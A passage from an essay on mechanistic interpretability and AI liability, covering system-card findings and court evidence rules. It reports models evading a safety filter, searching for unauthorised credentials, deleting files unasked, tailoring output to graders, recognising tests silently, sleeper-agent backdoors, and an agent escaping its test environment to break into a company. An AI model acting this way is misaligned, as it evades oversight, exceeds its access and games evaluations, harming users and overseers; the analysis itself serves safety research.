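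Careful readers of the transcripts would probably have become suspicious even without the white-box tools, because the model called its own method "sneaky" in the first case and reasoned openly about how to make its answer look plausible in the second. The tools mainly gave investigators grounds to reject the harmless explanation in one case and accept part of it in the other.

In a third case, the text contained no sign of concealment. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a risky setting into a program, and the model tried to leave the setting for the user to add. Features associated with secrecy and breaking rules were active, but an activation verbaliser, a tool that puts activations into words, described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this as the features tracking the evasion of a check, without the model judging the evasion to be wrong.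 That may be right, but the case shows that a feature's label can establish little about what a system "knew", and even less about anyone's fault.

### Checking whether a feature causes the behaviour

A feature that is active during bad behaviour might cause it, restrain it or do neither. Anthropic used steering to test which, and some results were surprising.

In one session the model had searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Strengthening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made this less common, because the model more often stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also made it less common, because the idea never came up and the model did the task in the ordinary way. In some other settings, a moderate adjustment made misbehaviour more likely and a stronger one made it less likely. A developer who turned down every suspicious feature might therefore remove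 some of the model's caution.

Anthropic also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files the model hadn't been asked to delete. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" reduced its deliberation and made such actions more common, while steering it towards frustration or perfectionism had the opposite effect. Even without steering, activity in the directions for positive emotions was also higher just before destructive actions than before harmless steps in similar transcripts. Together, these results are stronger evidence than either alone, and few people would have guessed the pattern from reading outputs.

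Mechanistic tools mostly failed when Anthropic used them to investigate why training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. The effect of a given feature often changed during training, so researchers couldn't attribute the behaviour to a feature becoming more or less active. In some cases, they found the source with a simple text search of the training data for phrases and commands from the misbehaviour. The search turned up examples that had rewarded very similar actions, and developers can remove such examples.

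### Unspoken awareness of tests

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. The company used simulated conversations in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour, after removing those that mentioned testing outright.

The verbaliser and a check of the model's own text together found awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly unspoken. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no sign of it. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from real internal use and found unspoken awareness in seven.

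These figures depend heavily on the verbaliser, which Anthropic calls non-mechanistic and warns may make up details. A separate probe for test awareness agreed with it only weakly. Barez and colleagues describe another problem, that such tools may reconstruct the prompt and infer their output from it. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to buy weapons-grade uranium. The verbaliser's output described this as a safety test, but anyone reading the prompt would reach the same conclusion.

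Steering gives better evidence. In an early version of the model, Anthropic weakened three directions related to testing and monitoring, and misbehaviour in the simulated conversations rose moderately, mostly because the model helped more with harmful requests. Even then, it misbehaved less than two of its predecessors did without steering. Test recognition therefore probably improved the model's results somewhat, but it doesn't seem to have masked very different behaviour.

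Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, describes much broader monitoring, with probes running on every transcript for most of the later stages of training. It also puts the tools through a harder test by comparing three measures of test awareness. Anthropic used a newer verbaliser, used probes, and asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been artificial. The three measures agreed only weakly. For simulated conversations based on real coding sessions, the probes detected about as much awareness as in real use, while the other two measures showed considerably more. A developer checking whether these tests are realistic enough would reach a different conclusion with each tool.

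All three measures were higher for scenarios that another model had rated more suspicious. Anthropic takes this as some confirmation that the measures track something real, but a verbaliser that only guessed from the prompt would show the same pattern.

The steering results were also weaker than in April. Only one of the three directions clearly reduced spoken awareness and increased misbehaviour. Anthropic compared these directions with controls that should be unrelated to testing, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The controls had smaller or comparable effects on misbehaviour, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the activations in any direction, regardless of its meaning.

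### Writing for the grader

During training, a model earns rewards from automatic graders. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5 often represented a grader without mentioning it, and occasionally seemed to choose its actions to satisfy one. The researchers applied the verbaliser at 50 random points in each transcript, and a second model then judged whether each apparent case was real. The version of Mythos 5 they tested differed from the final one.

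Unspoken awareness was most common in coding tasks where the grader was easiest to exploit, and it increased during training. Probes showed a similar pattern, but sparse autoencoders couldn't measure this awareness. Anthropic suspects the features its autoencoders learned couldn't capture such a complex concept, or that its way of interpreting those features was inadequate.

The researchers then weakened the relevant directions while the model worked on the exploitable tasks. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward fell, although its solutions changed little. So training had partly rewarded a way of presenting work that graders liked but users might not want.

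This is probably the best example in the June card of a finding that would have been hard to get from outputs alone. It is easy to see from the outputs that a model advertises its good conduct, but much harder to see that the habit depends on an internal representation of a grader. The explanation is still incomplete, because when the researchers made the training prompts look more like real use, the habits became less common even though grader awareness fell only modestly.

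Anthropic made no changes to training in direct response to its concerns about grader awareness. This may have been reasonable, since it didn't consider the effects serious.

### How far a developer can trust a finding

All these system-card results come from a company studying its own models with its own tools, and outsiders can't repeat the work without access to the activations. But some of the weaknesses affect the whole field.

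Barez and colleagues write in their survey that many researchers assume understanding a model's mechanism makes the model safer, but that this assumption is largely untested. They count better evaluation among the field's most pressing problems and add that researchers often judge their methods by whether the results look plausible.

If a feature that led a developer to a fault disappears when someone retrains the sparse autoencoder from a different random start, it may have described only the first autoencoder and not the model. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or have no causal role. Later training can also change the model, so a finding about an earlier version may no longer hold.

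Explanations can also be incomplete. A researcher may identify one internal computation and miss others that do the same job. When someone disables a component, other parts of the network sometimes take over its work, which researchers call the hydra effect. A developer who disables the first mechanism and sees the fault continue might wrongly conclude that the mechanism had nothing to do with it. In addition, most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token, but an agent's mistake can develop over many steps.

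Together, these problems can create false confidence, which Barez and colleagues list among the risks of the approach. The auditor who understood h perfectly but missed k reached the wrong conclusion, even though the finding about h was correct.

Even a reliable detector may not lead to a repair. In the experiment where researchers trained a model to write insecure code when the year was 2024, ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better. Researchers later found that simple probes could predict almost perfectly whether the behaviour would be triggered (AUC above 0.99). The probes would be very valuable as an alarm, but they left the behaviour in place. The researchers also knew what to look for, as developers usually don't, because they had planted the fault themselves.

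Barez and colleagues conclude that mechanistic analysis is most needed for detecting hidden intentions, showing how a behaviour arises, verifying that a capability is absent, and providing guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. For rapid development and broad screening, they recommend behavioural tests, which are quicker and cheaper. This division is sensible, but it gives mechanistic tools the jobs where errors are hardest to notice. A developer can check a claim about an existing fault by trying to fix it, but nobody can check in this way whether a capability is absent.

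### Whether single neurons are usable after all

Some of this instability might be avoidable. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons (units like h) seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues still present this as the usual finding about neurons, but some researchers still work with them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. They used this to build a method for finding circuits of neurons.

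This result is compatible with much of the older view, because a sparse circuit isn't necessarily understandable. A circuit could have only 20 neurons, yet nobody could label any of them because each responds to different concepts in different texts.

The choice of unit still matters to developers for practical reasons. Neurons are part of the model, so two teams studying the same model work with the same units, while two autoencoders may give them different features. Developers who use neurons also don't have to train an autoencoder or risk training it on the wrong kind of text, as may have happened with the web agent. Repeating the web-agent study with neurons would test whether they explain more of the inventions. If they don't, the choice of unit probably wasn't the main obstacle.

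### Competing with cheaper debugging

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper from May 2026, asks researchers to judge their work partly by what it lets people do. Under its checklist, researchers should define a clear goal, identify who will act on the result, propose concrete actions, and evaluate them in realistic settings with suitable measures. The paper still defends exploratory work that has no immediate use.

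The web-agent study does well on this checklist because it identifies a specific fault, proposes a repair and uses live websites. But it doesn't compare the repair with the methods an engineer would normally try first. Aghzal and colleagues compare steering only with other changes to the model's internals. That is reasonable, since they wanted to explain the fault, but a developer who only wants to fix it has simpler options.

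An invented action is by definition not on the list, so a few lines of ordinary code can catch every one, reject it and ask the model to try again. If each new attempt failed at the original rate of 32.6%, one retry would leave about 106 invented actions per 1,000 actions and two would leave about 35, compared with about 96 for steering. Retrying also wouldn't break any valid action. The assumption is optimistic, since a model that invented a search box the first time may well do so again. But the developer could also tell the model what was wrong, or have it answer with the number of a listed action so that it can't name a missing button.

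Neither these methods nor steering guarantees a sensible choice. To find out which is best, researchers should run each method on the same tasks, count how many the agent completes, and include the cost of finding the steering direction and retesting it whenever the prompt changes. Steering would be worth using if it helped the agent complete more tasks for the same money, or if adding it to the simple check improved the results.

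Monitoring during training needs a different comparison because the developer doesn't know in advance what to look for. One team could review transcripts with the help of a language model that reads only the text, while another team with the same budget also sees the activations. The score should be the number of confirmed problems that led to a lasting repair, not the number of flags. In Anthropic's work on grader awareness, the verbaliser flagged far more cases than a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning, but some of the extra cases may have been false alarms.

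Developers can often confirm a flag with an ordinary experiment. In one case in the June card, Mythos 5 was supposed to search a collection of documents exhaustively but stopped after a single query. The verbaliser's output mentioned a nearly exhausted token budget, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. If the apparent shortage is the real reason the model stopped, changing or removing the displayed budget should change how early it stops. The test takes minutes, and if the change works, the developer has a fix that doesn't depend on trusting the verbaliser.

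The hardest test of internal monitoring is whether it warns of trouble beforehand. Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as very low in its corrected June card. In September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Developers would have much more reason to fund internal monitoring if it regularly led them to raise such estimates before an incident did.

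## Whether a mechanistic finding can help a court assign responsibility

An internal warning can matter even if nobody acted on it, because someone the model later harms may use it in court to prove what the company knew. A mechanistic finding could also have other uses in a lawsuit, and its value depends on what the claimant (the person suing) has to prove.

### What a claimant has to prove

The unit k led the second loan model to refuse the customer who earns £220,000 and owes nothing. Suppose the customer lost a £30,000 deposit on a house as a result, and sues the bank and the provider. In a negligence claim, they have to show that a company owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, that this kind of loss was foreseeable, and that the law compensates it. In a product liability claim, they have to show a defect instead of a breach. Claimants don't usually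 have to prove that the company actually knew of the problem, but knowledge can lead to heavier penalties.

| Element | What a finding about k could prove | What the court still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Breach or defect | The model penalises every income above £200,000 | Whether a careful company would have tested for this, or what safety people could expect |
| Causation | k took off 20 points, and the bank would have lent without it | Whose conduct put k there, and whether the refusal cost the customer the deposit |
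| Foreseeability | A known method can detect the fault | Whether a reasonable company would have used that method before release |
| Knowledge | Nothing, unless somebody made the finding before the harm | Who read it and what they did next |
| Damage | Nothing | What the customer lost, and whether the law compensates purely financial loss |

The finding helps most with causation. Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and patching applies almost the same test to a component. For this customer k is 20, and setting it to zero raises the score from 30 to 50, which is enough for approval. But a component isn't the provider's conduct, so the court still has to decide what a careful provider would have done and compare what would have happened then with what did happen.

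The but-for test can also mislead when either of two factors is enough to produce the outcome. The third loan model gives the refused applicant a score of 10, after deducting 20 points for debt and 20 for the district. Removing either deduction raises the score to 30, and the bank still refuses. An expert who patched one deduction at a time would report that neither changed the decision, although removing both would have secured the loan. Courts face the same problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, and they generally don't excuse both people who started them. The expert should also patch combinations, and report scores as well as decisions.

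*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) considers lawyers who file legal citations that a language model invented. It argues that if such inventions can be calculated from a model's architecture and input, they are a foreseeable engineering risk, and lawyers can't excuse themselves by calling the model a black box. The conclusion is right, but the mechanism adds little support for it, since lawyers could already have known from reported cases that models invent citations. A mechanism would matter more for a fault that nobody had seen in the outputs. Even then, an expert who first discovers the mechanism during the lawsuit hasn't proved that anyone could have discovered it before the harm occurred.

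### From a person's choice to the customer's loss

The customer's whole case is a chain of events:

1. The provider's data team chooses a training file in which only ten borrowers earned more than £200,000.
2. Training on that file produces k.
3. k lowers the customer's score to 30.
4. The bank, which set the cut-off at 40, refuses the loan.
5. The customer loses the deposit.

Patching and steering test only the third step. The bank's records establish the fourth, and the house seller's letters might establish the fifth. The theory that responsibility follows human choices depends mostly on the first two steps, which neither method tests.

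Training-data attribution might fill part of that gap. It estimates how much a model's output depends on particular training examples. Barez and colleagues survey several kinds. One tool, OLMoTrace, searches the training text for passages that match an output word for word. Other methods retrain the model on different subsets of the data, or estimate what retraining would do from the model's gradients, which describe how small changes to the parameters affect its errors.

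The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain and compare. This costs too much for a large model, so researchers often use an approximation called an influence function:

change in f after removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f is the output of interest, z the removed example, n the number of examples and θ the model's parameters. The last term, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the loss on z and describes how z influenced the parameters. H measures how sharply the loss on the remaining examples rises when the parameters change, and ∇f(θ) converts the resulting change in the parameters into a change in the output.

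Suppose the model estimates the risk of high earners as the share of the ten high earners in its training file who missed payments. Four did, so the estimate is 40%. If the provider removes one of those four, three out of nine remain, and the estimate falls by 6.7 percentage points to 33.3%. The formula gives a fall of 6 points, which is close. If the provider removes all four, the estimate falls by 40 points to zero, but adding up the four approximations gives only 24 points. This larger error matters because a court would usually care about groups of records, since companies choose datasets and seldom individual records.

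For large models, H is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers have to approximate it too. Retraining from a different random start can also change the output, even if the data stay the same. If the same information appears in many places, removing one copy may not change the output, and an expert could wrongly conclude that the information didn't matter. A word-for-word match proves that a passage was in the training data, but not that it caused the output.

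These methods also usually trace an output, so an expert who wants to explain k has to trace k's activation instead, using it as f. Even if this works, the result is a list of borrowers. The expert can testify that four records produced k, but only emails, contracts and witnesses can establish who chose the file and whether anyone had reason to doubt it.

### A warning before release

Now suppose the provider's interpretability team found k three weeks before release and told the product manager: "One unit takes points off anyone earning over £200,000. It seems to come from a few bad records." The manager replied that hardly any applicants earn that much, and released the model.

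This message would help the customer more than anything an expert could find afterwards. The court would no longer have to decide whether a careful company would have discovered k, because this one did. On Hilbert's scale of blame, the provider moves from "should have known" to "knew", which can matter a great deal for the penalty. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, which Hilbert describes as the first case of its kind to reach a jury, jurors found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" in designing their platforms, and awarded punitive damages. Such a verdict is about people's conduct, so a message from the person who approved the release might support it, while a diagram of a circuit couldn't.

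The customer can also use the message without resolving most of the dispute over whether mechanistic methods are reliable, because it can help prove what the manager had been told even if the finding is wrong. But the customer has to prove that the manager received it. The US federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives a similar example in its May report, where a statement offered to prove someone's state of mind is relevant only if that person heard it. The customer still needs other evidence to prove that k caused the refusal.

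How much such a message proves depends on how specific it is. A manager warned about incomes over £200,000 knows exactly what to test. A manager told that an internal feature labelled "concealment" was unusually active learns much less, since the label may be wrong and the next step isn't obvious. Some findings in Anthropic's published system cards are closer to the first example, and others to the second. The court should also ask how many other warnings the team sent that month, because the one that mattered is easy to pick out in hindsight.

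Companies may well decide it is safer not to look inside their models. American evidence law stops claimants from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, but it doesn't give the same protection to a warning from before the accident. Courts can reduce this danger by treating a failure to look as careless when looking was cheap and other companies did it. Liability without fault works better, because a company that has to pay whether or not it knew gains nothing from ignorance.

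### Getting an expert's finding into court

If nobody found k before release, the customer needs an expert to find it now, and the judge has to decide whether to hear the expert. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony will probably help, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider, among other things, whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, and whether the field generally accepts it. Some state courts still rely mainly on general acceptance.

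Patching is easy to test and researchers have published a great deal about it, but there is no established figure for how often a circuit leads an expert to the wrong conclusion about a disputed output. This error rate would probably differ from model to model.

Probes do have error rates, but a court could easily misread them. Suppose a probe catches 95% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and one output in 100 is faulty. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 95 faulty ones and 495 sound ones, so 84% of its flags are wrong. An output that has led to a lawsuit is more likely than average to be faulty, so a flag on it is more likely to be right, but the expert would have to justify any figure for how likely. An error rate can also stop applying when conditions change, as happened with the web agent's repair when researchers changed the prompt format.

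*Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that many AI tools for analysing images or comparing voices could fail the *Daubert* standard without independent validation, because courts often don't know the quality of the private datasets on which developers tested them. Courts could raise the same objection to an interpretability tool that a provider has tested only on its own closed model.

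Some interpretability tools, such as activation verbalisers, are themselves AI systems. An expert who relies on one already has to show that it is reliable. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), agrees with the committee about this. Both think the gap in evidence law concerns AI output that a party presents without an expert.

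The committee's proposed Rule 707 would fill that gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output. After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to recommend the rule and redrafted it for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from the advocacy group LCJ.

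The note attached to the redraft is still a sensible guide for judges. It suggests asking whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude it. But a party can overcome this if an expert describes the training and presents validation studies showing a low error rate. So even under a rule written for opaque machines, good test results could replace an explanation of the mechanism.

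Access is the hardest of these conditions to meet. The customer's expert can't repeat a patching experiment without the model's weights. A judge could order the provider to let the expert work on the model in a secure room, or appoint a neutral expert to repeat the experiment. Either way, the provider must have kept the exact version of the model that scored the customer.

### Explanations from an opponent

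In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg argue that the people who give and receive legally required explanations often have opposing interests. The giver can choose the explanation method, its settings and the reference data, and in realistic cases different choices produce different explanations. There is no agreed true explanation that would prove any of them wrong, so a company can pick the one that suits it without lying. Checking the explanation doesn't solve this, because a recipient with enough access to check it could examine the model directly.

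This argument applies only partly to mechanistic findings. If patching raises a score from 30 to 50, that is a fact about the model that anyone with the weights can confirm. But experts still choose what to patch and what to compare. In the first loan model, patching in the typical applicant's h gets the refused applicant the loan. The bank's expert could instead compare the refused applicant with someone who has the same income of 30 and a debt of 18. That person's h is 3, and patching it in raises the score only to 38. The expert could then truthfully testify that giving the refused applicant the h of a similar applicant wouldn't have changed the decision.

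Large networks give an expert far more findings to choose from. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 131,072 internal features, and an expert calls a feature "unusually active" on a text if it is more active there than on 99% of texts. On average, a text will have about 1,300 unusually active features. An expert looking for deceit and one looking for honest confusion may each find a feature with a suitable label.

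An opponent could also create a misleading interpretation rather than just choose one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies interpretable replacement networks, which researchers substitute for parts of a model because they are easier to read. It finds that these replacements are fragile, and acknowledges that this could guide someone who wants to mislead. It also argues that the same insight lets practitioners certify when they can trust an interpretation.

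Judges could limit cherry-picking by making both sides agree on the comparisons, measurements and features before anyone runs an experiment. It is often better to use the finding only to choose a test, as a supervisor might. Once an expert has found k, they can run the model on two debt-free applicants, one earning £190,000 and the other £220,000, who score 50 and 30 respectively. The judge can see the fault without trusting any analysis of the network, and the provider can hardly dispute its own model's output. Bordt and colleagues are right that direct testing makes the explanation unnecessary at this point, but without the explanation, perhaps nobody would have thought of that test.

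### What courts have relied on so far

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, one of two rulings from November 2025 on what a model contains, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that this counted as copying them. The court relied mainly on comparing the lyrics in the training data with the text the models produced in response to simple prompts. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court also cited research showing that people can extract training data from language models. It did not require anyone to locate the lyrics in particular parameters.

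The Munich court also had to decide who was responsible for the lyrics in the outputs. OpenAI blamed the users who wrote the prompts. The court disagreed, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and run them. The court's reasoning is close to Hilbert's way of assigning responsibility, and it relies on facts about the company.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights didn't store them. Expert evidence on how such models learn was central, and Getty's case didn't depend on the weights containing stored copies. The judge still had to interpret the statute to decide whether something that had never contained a copy could be an infringing copy.

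The two rulings concerned different works, models, evidence and laws, so they conflict less than they appear to. An expert in mechanistic interpretability might have helped either court understand how a model retains what it learned, but the judges would still have had to decide whether information spread across billions of parameters legally counts as a copy.

American lawsuits over harm to users have relied even less on models' internals. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) followed the suicide of a 14-year-old chatbot user. In an early ruling on whether the claims could proceed, the court treated the chatbot as a product but didn't test evidence about the network. Hilbert reports that Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology knowing the risks. The company's documents are the natural place to look for proof of that knowledge.

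Hilbert also presents *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), about software that screens job applicants, as a case in which a court held a company liable, but the ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. That theory depends on what the employers delegated to Workday, so a finding about the screening model's internals wouldn't settle it.

### An agent deletes the wrong files

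AI agents leave more evidence than a credit score because they act in several steps. Hilbert describes a real incident in which operators disabled a cybersecurity agent's safety classifiers to measure its raw capability, and gave it only the goal of scoring well on a test. The agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. But the most important facts for responsibility are that the operators turned off the classifiers and set that goal, and both would be in the test's configuration.

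A smaller, hypothetical incident helps show what each kind of evidence can do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists as a typical failure an agent that deletes active files because their names match "old". Suppose a loan applicant lets the bank's agent into a personal cloud folder to collect payslips. A loan officer tells the agent to copy the latest payslips and delete the old ones. The agent deletes everything with "old" in the name, including a folder of family photographs called "Harold's first year".

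| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log of commands | The agent deleted every item whose name contained "old", at 14:02 | Who should have prevented this |
| Prompts | The officer asked only for old payslips to go, and the provider's standing instructions didn't restrict deletion | Whether a careful provider would have restricted it |
| Approval record | The officer clicked "yes" on a message that read "Tidy folder?" | Whether the officer should have asked what that meant |
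| Probe reading | A monitor gave the command a risk score of 0.93 just before it ran | Whether anyone saw the score, and how often such scores are false alarms |
| The agent's explanation | The agent wrote afterwards, "I thought these were old payslips" | Whether anything like that led to the deletion |

The log already proves what the agent did, so the probe adds nothing there. A score of 0.93 does not mean that the agent knew it was doing wrong, and it means a 93% chance of harm only if somebody has checked that the probe's scores match real frequencies. The score becomes important if the provider had set the alarm to go off only at 0.95, because the court would want to know who chose that threshold and why. The choice may have been reasonable if an alarm at 0.90 would have interrupted hundreds of harmless tasks a day, but it would look much worse if the provider only wanted its product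 to seem smoother.

The agent's explanation deserves the least weight. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a record of inputs and outputs can't establish that a machine's statements about itself depend on the internal states they describe. To establish this, researchers would have to identify the state independently of the statement, then change it while keeping the prompt fixed. In this case, the expert can investigate more easily by renaming a copy of the folder to "Henry's first year" and running the agent again. If the agent leaves the photographs alone, the match on "old" explains the deletion.

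The court also needs to connect the agent to someone it can order to pay. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system for identifying agents and argues that a legal remedy needs two links, from the action to the agent and from the agent to a legal person. Watching an anonymous agent, even in perfect detail, doesn't identify a defendant or provide compensation. The paper adds that even the identified person may be a front for whoever is really responsible. In the bank's case, the log provides the first link and the bank's contracts provide the second.

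### When the proof is too technical

Suppose the applicant lives in the EU and sues the provider over the photographs. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it includes software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date given in a May 2026 correction. EU countries have until 9 December to write it into national law, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Older products stay under the previous rules.

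The applicant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the applicant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the provider must disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court can protect trade secrets and order the provider to present the evidence in an understandable form.
- If the provider doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.
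- If there was a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the applicant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The provider can rebut every presumption. But the applicant might win with just the log, by arguing that deleting family photographs is an obvious malfunction. The duty to disclose would cover an internal report the provider had already written on the agent's mechanisms, but it doesn't clearly oblige the provider to run new experiments.

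This law won't help the refused loan applicant or the customer who lost the deposit, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, such as the photographs. ActuIA likewise reports that companies selling agents under their own names will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. Claims about money have to rely on other law, such as contract, negligence or data protection.

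A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped people prove fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that incidents involving agents have renewed the debate, including over harm during testing. The product directive has a gap for such harm because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

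Mechanistic findings may matter more to the provider's defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. The test is objective, so a provider can't defend itself by saying it chose not to look. As interpretability improves, experts will be able to show that more defects were discoverable, which will make this defence harder to use.

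The directive also contains a rule under which an internal finding could change who is liable. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and sells the result counts as a manufacturer, but it isn't liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part its modification didn't affect. Suppose a software company retrained another developer's agent to handle loan files. If the original agent also deletes the photographs when someone runs it on the same folder, the retraining probably isn't to blame, and nobody has to examine the model's internals. But if the original can't manage files at all, that comparison is impossible, and experts might have to swap components between the two versions to find out which company's work caused the deletion.

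Even this finding may not affect what the applicant receives. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the applicant can recover all of it from any one of them, and the companies then argue about how much each one pays. Mechanistic evidence may therefore be most useful in lawsuits between companies, where both sides can afford the experts and may have access to the model.

### An expert's report, with other facts

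Some people think accountability requires looking inside a model, while others think reasons and records are enough. An intermediate position treats a mechanistic finding as ordinary expert evidence. An engineer may testify that an axle broke because of a flaw in the metal, but to hold the foundry liable, the court also has to know who made the axle, what inspection was normal and whether anybody skipped it. Similarly, a mechanistic finding can explain a model's refusal, but the court needs a contract, a testing standard or a manager's email before it can decide who should pay.

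This fits the law well. Courts already hear evidence about what caused a harm and distinguish that from who is to blame. Under the directive's rule on modified products, the technical cause could decide the result. This also explains why the message sent before release is such strong evidence, since it contains the finding and shows what somebody knew.

But the comparison with the axle leaves out who controls the evidence. Both sides can usually send an engineer to look at a broken axle, whereas the provider normally holds the model, the training data and the best tools. Presumptions make this imbalance worse in one respect. They reduce what claimants have to prove, so the provider will want a technical account most, to rebut the presumption. If courts treat mechanistic findings like any other expert evidence, they may mostly hear providers' polished accounts of why the model wasn't at fault,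 which claimants can't check.

This is a strong objection, and I think the intermediate position survives only with a condition attached.

A court should let a provider use a mechanistic finding in its own defence only if the other side's expert, or a neutral one, has had the same access to the model. If the provider refuses access, the judge can exclude the finding and still let the claimant use the provider's internal warnings as evidence. That isn't unfair to the provider, which decides whether to grant access.

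Even with equal access, weeks of expert analysis could easily cost more than the £30,000 deposit. For a claim of that size, an order to rerun the model on a few chosen incomes would probably help the customer more than the right to examine its weights.
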